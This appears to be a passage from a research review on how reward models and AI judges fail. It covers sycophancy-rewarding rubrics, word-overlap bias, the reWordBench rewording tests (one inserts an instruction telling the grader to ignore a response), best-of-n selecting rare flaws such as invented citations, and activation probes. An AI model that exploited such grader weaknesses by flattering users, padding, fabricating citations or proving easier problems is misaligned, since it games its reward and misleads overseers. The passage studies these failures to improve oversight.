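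An AI judge's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model for 1,000 steps against judges using such rubrics. The trained model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts when the rubrics emphasized the values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasized the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

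Oversight signals that favor sycophancy may not be the main reason chatbots are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But all three families used methods that learn directly from preference pairs, so these results are weaker evidence about training against a separate reward model.

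Judges can also defer to opinions that don't come from the user. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that use software tools to check an AI agent's work. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but it failed the agent after reading a false note from an "expert", and the score fell from 0.99 to 0.70.

### Repeating the request

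Suppose a user asks which vegetables to plant in October in a garden that gets little sun. One response reads, "Planting vegetables in October in a garden that gets little sun depends on the vegetables, the garden and the sun." This response is useless, but it contains almost every important word in the request. A reward model that counted shared words would give it a high score, and that score would fall sharply if the request were replaced with a random prompt.

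*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures this kind of overlap as the share of words in the response that also appear in the prompt. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a related weakness in judges that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The judges showed some understanding of meaning, but the presence of the query's exact words in the passage still strongly influenced them. Swapping in a similarly worded prompt would help detect such a judge.

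Rubrics can reward similar padding. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that check whether the response contains something. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria. Even if every criterion comes from the user's request, a language model can earn points by including everything that might be in the rubric.

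### When rewording changes the ranking

A grader may also judge whether a response answers the prompt, but do so unreliably. To test this, Wu and colleagues built *reWordBench*, which alters the prompts and responses in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some alterations are ordinary, such as typos and paraphrases. A stranger one places the preferred response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and another encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet.

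The study tested ten of the top reward models from December 2024, including three that generate text. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of alteration, often to below 50%. The most accurate of the seven conventional models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

One large drop in accuracy came from changing only the format of the solutions, with the prompt left as it was. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". A program that looked only for the box would get every pair right. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. A model that relied entirely on the box would have fallen to 0%, so these models were also using something else.

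Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores. With $s$ as the human rating, the loss for one response is:

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term rewards agreement with people and the second rewards consistency, with $\alpha$ set to 10. The table compares this model's accuracy with an ordinary model's.

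| RewardBench category | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

When the text changed, the consistent model lost less accuracy than the ordinary model in every category, although it had trained only on paraphrases. It was less accurate on the original text, and on safety it was less accurate on the altered text too. When the models were used in best-of-64 and a related training method, an AI judge preferred the consistent model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

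Few users write in code or fill their requests with quotation marks, so the average drop overstates the problem in ordinary use. Paraphrasing is a fairer test, and the ordinary model dropped 5 to 12 points on it, depending on the category. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, though, found that rewording a prompt barely changed the scores. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues also reworded the responses, and even a small change in score can reverse the ranking of two responses with similar scores.

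### How a rare flaw wins as n grows

Developers usually test a grader on typical responses, but the one that wins best-of-n may be far from typical.

Imagine a reward model that gives a correct response 2 points and a wrong one 1 point. It also adds 1.5 points for an invented citation, whatever the prompt, and subtracts 4 points if the response is off topic. For a typical prompt, a language model's responses are all on topic and fall into three groups:

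| Response | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2 |
| Wrong | 49% | 1 |
| Wrong, with an invented citation | 1% | 2.5 |

This reward model would do very well in the usual tests. It scores a correct response above a wrong one 98% of the time. Swapping in a random prompt lowers every score by 4 points, which gives a wrong-prompt margin of almost 8 standard deviations. The citation bonus adds only 0.015 points to the average score.

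Best-of-n picks a correct response if there is at least one among the candidates and none of them has an invented citation. The probability is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.99^n - 0.49^n$$

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response picked | 50% | 90% | 85% | 53% | 8% |

Selection works well with four candidates. With 256, at least one candidate very likely contains an invented citation, and such a candidate always wins. A developer who tried only best-of-4 would not see this problem.

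Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the language model's responses that score no higher than this one. If no scores tie, best-of-n changes the probability of the flaw by:

$$n \,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{n-1}\big)$$

For a middling response, $U$ is 0.5, and $U^{63}$ is practically zero. For large $n$, the result therefore depends almost entirely on how common the flaw is among the very highest scores. Average scores and accuracy on random pairs are weak evidence of how common it is there.

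Their experiments support the formula's main prediction. As n grew, best-of-n picked more sycophantic responses on prompts where a reward model scored agreement above correction, and fewer on the other prompts. This flaw depends on the prompt, but the formula also applies to flaws that don't.

A response-only preference doesn't always do much damage. Fein and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem in a set. Among solutions to the same problem, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.076 across the five reward models. Removing the length direction reduced it to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The risk may be greater in reinforcement learning, because the language model can learn to write responses it would almost never have produced at the start of training.

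### Selecting from four ordinary responses

Selection can also fail without any unusual responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Its choices achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over random selection. It picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Landesberg traces the failure to two causes. About three-quarters of the variation in the judge's ratings was between prompts, and so was most of the variation in the reference labels. The judge could therefore agree with the labels about which prompts had received good responses, which doesn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different ratings, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

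Agreement across prompts therefore didn't make the judge good at selection. Similarly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the reward model with the largest wrong-prompt margin wasn't the most useful one.

When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and the gain was less dependable when the judge chose among four responses. But in pairs that had tied, the judge usually identified the better response once it had to compare them, so it could detect differences that its ratings had not shown.

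### Preferences that don't reach the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such information inside the judges. They left each judge unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations, to predict which of two responses people preferred.

The main test used the hard part of LLMBar, a collection by Zeng and colleagues. In that part, the more polished response is the one that misses the request. Across 50 judges, the verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses. The probes matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

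Much of this could come from length, since always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9% on these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. In a separate check on length-balanced pairs, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from unmeasured features, such as tone.

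The table shows six of the eight datasets. The length-only classifier is trained on labels from the same dataset, so it can learn whether longer or shorter responses tend to win.

| Dataset | Length only | Judges' verdicts, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, hard part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
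| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probes helped most where length strongly predicted the label and hardly at all elsewhere. They also gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. The first column is a partial-input result. On these pairs from RewardBench 2, a classifier that used only length was more accurate than either the judges or the probes.

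A probe that predicts the human label from a judge's activations doesn't show that the judge reached the right conclusion and then failed to report it. The probe learns from human labels and may combine information that the judge never combined. Mukherjee and Sitaram make this distinction themselves. They show that the information is present and that editing the activations can change the verdict, but not that the judge used the information to reach it. Removing the direction for length eliminated the judges' length bias but didn't improve their agreement with people.

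The probes can still be useful. On LLMBar, a small language model picked the better response 46% of the time when trained on preference labels from one judge's verdicts, 79% when trained on labels from the probe, and 83% when trained on human labels.

An unchanged verdict after a prompt swap doesn't prove that the judge failed to detect the mismatch. The judge's activations might still differ clearly between the right prompt and the wrong one, which an experimenter could check by training a probe to tell the two apart. But a developer who uses only the verdict still has an oversight signal that doesn't depend on the prompt.

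### When a score doesn't need the prompt

Some signals are useful even though they fail a deletion test. Suppose a user asks for a proof of a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the response contains a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. Lean's checker never receives the user's message, so deleting the message doesn't change the result. The checker still reliably determines whether the proof establishes the statement.

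A proof checker can't determine whether the statement being proved is the one the user wanted. If the language model writes its own statement, it could earn the reward by proving something easier. A developer can prevent this by supplying the statement, so the model only has to write the proof. Unit tests for computer programs similarly contain the parts of the request that the program must satisfy. Shapira and colleagues mention both proof checkers and unit tests as rewards that can track correctness directly. If such a reward favors bad responses, they treat this as a mistake in its specification.

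Reward models for worked mathematics solutions are a less certain case. Two of Xu and colleagues' models kept more than 70% of their benefit when the question was removed, probably because many solutions repeat its key facts. Such a reward model may be good enough for choosing among solutions from a language model that rarely misreads questions. Using it in reinforcement learning is riskier, because the language model could learn to restate a hard problem as an easier one and solve that correctly.

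A filter for dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia, needs the prompt even less often. A score that rose when the prompt was missing would be concerning.
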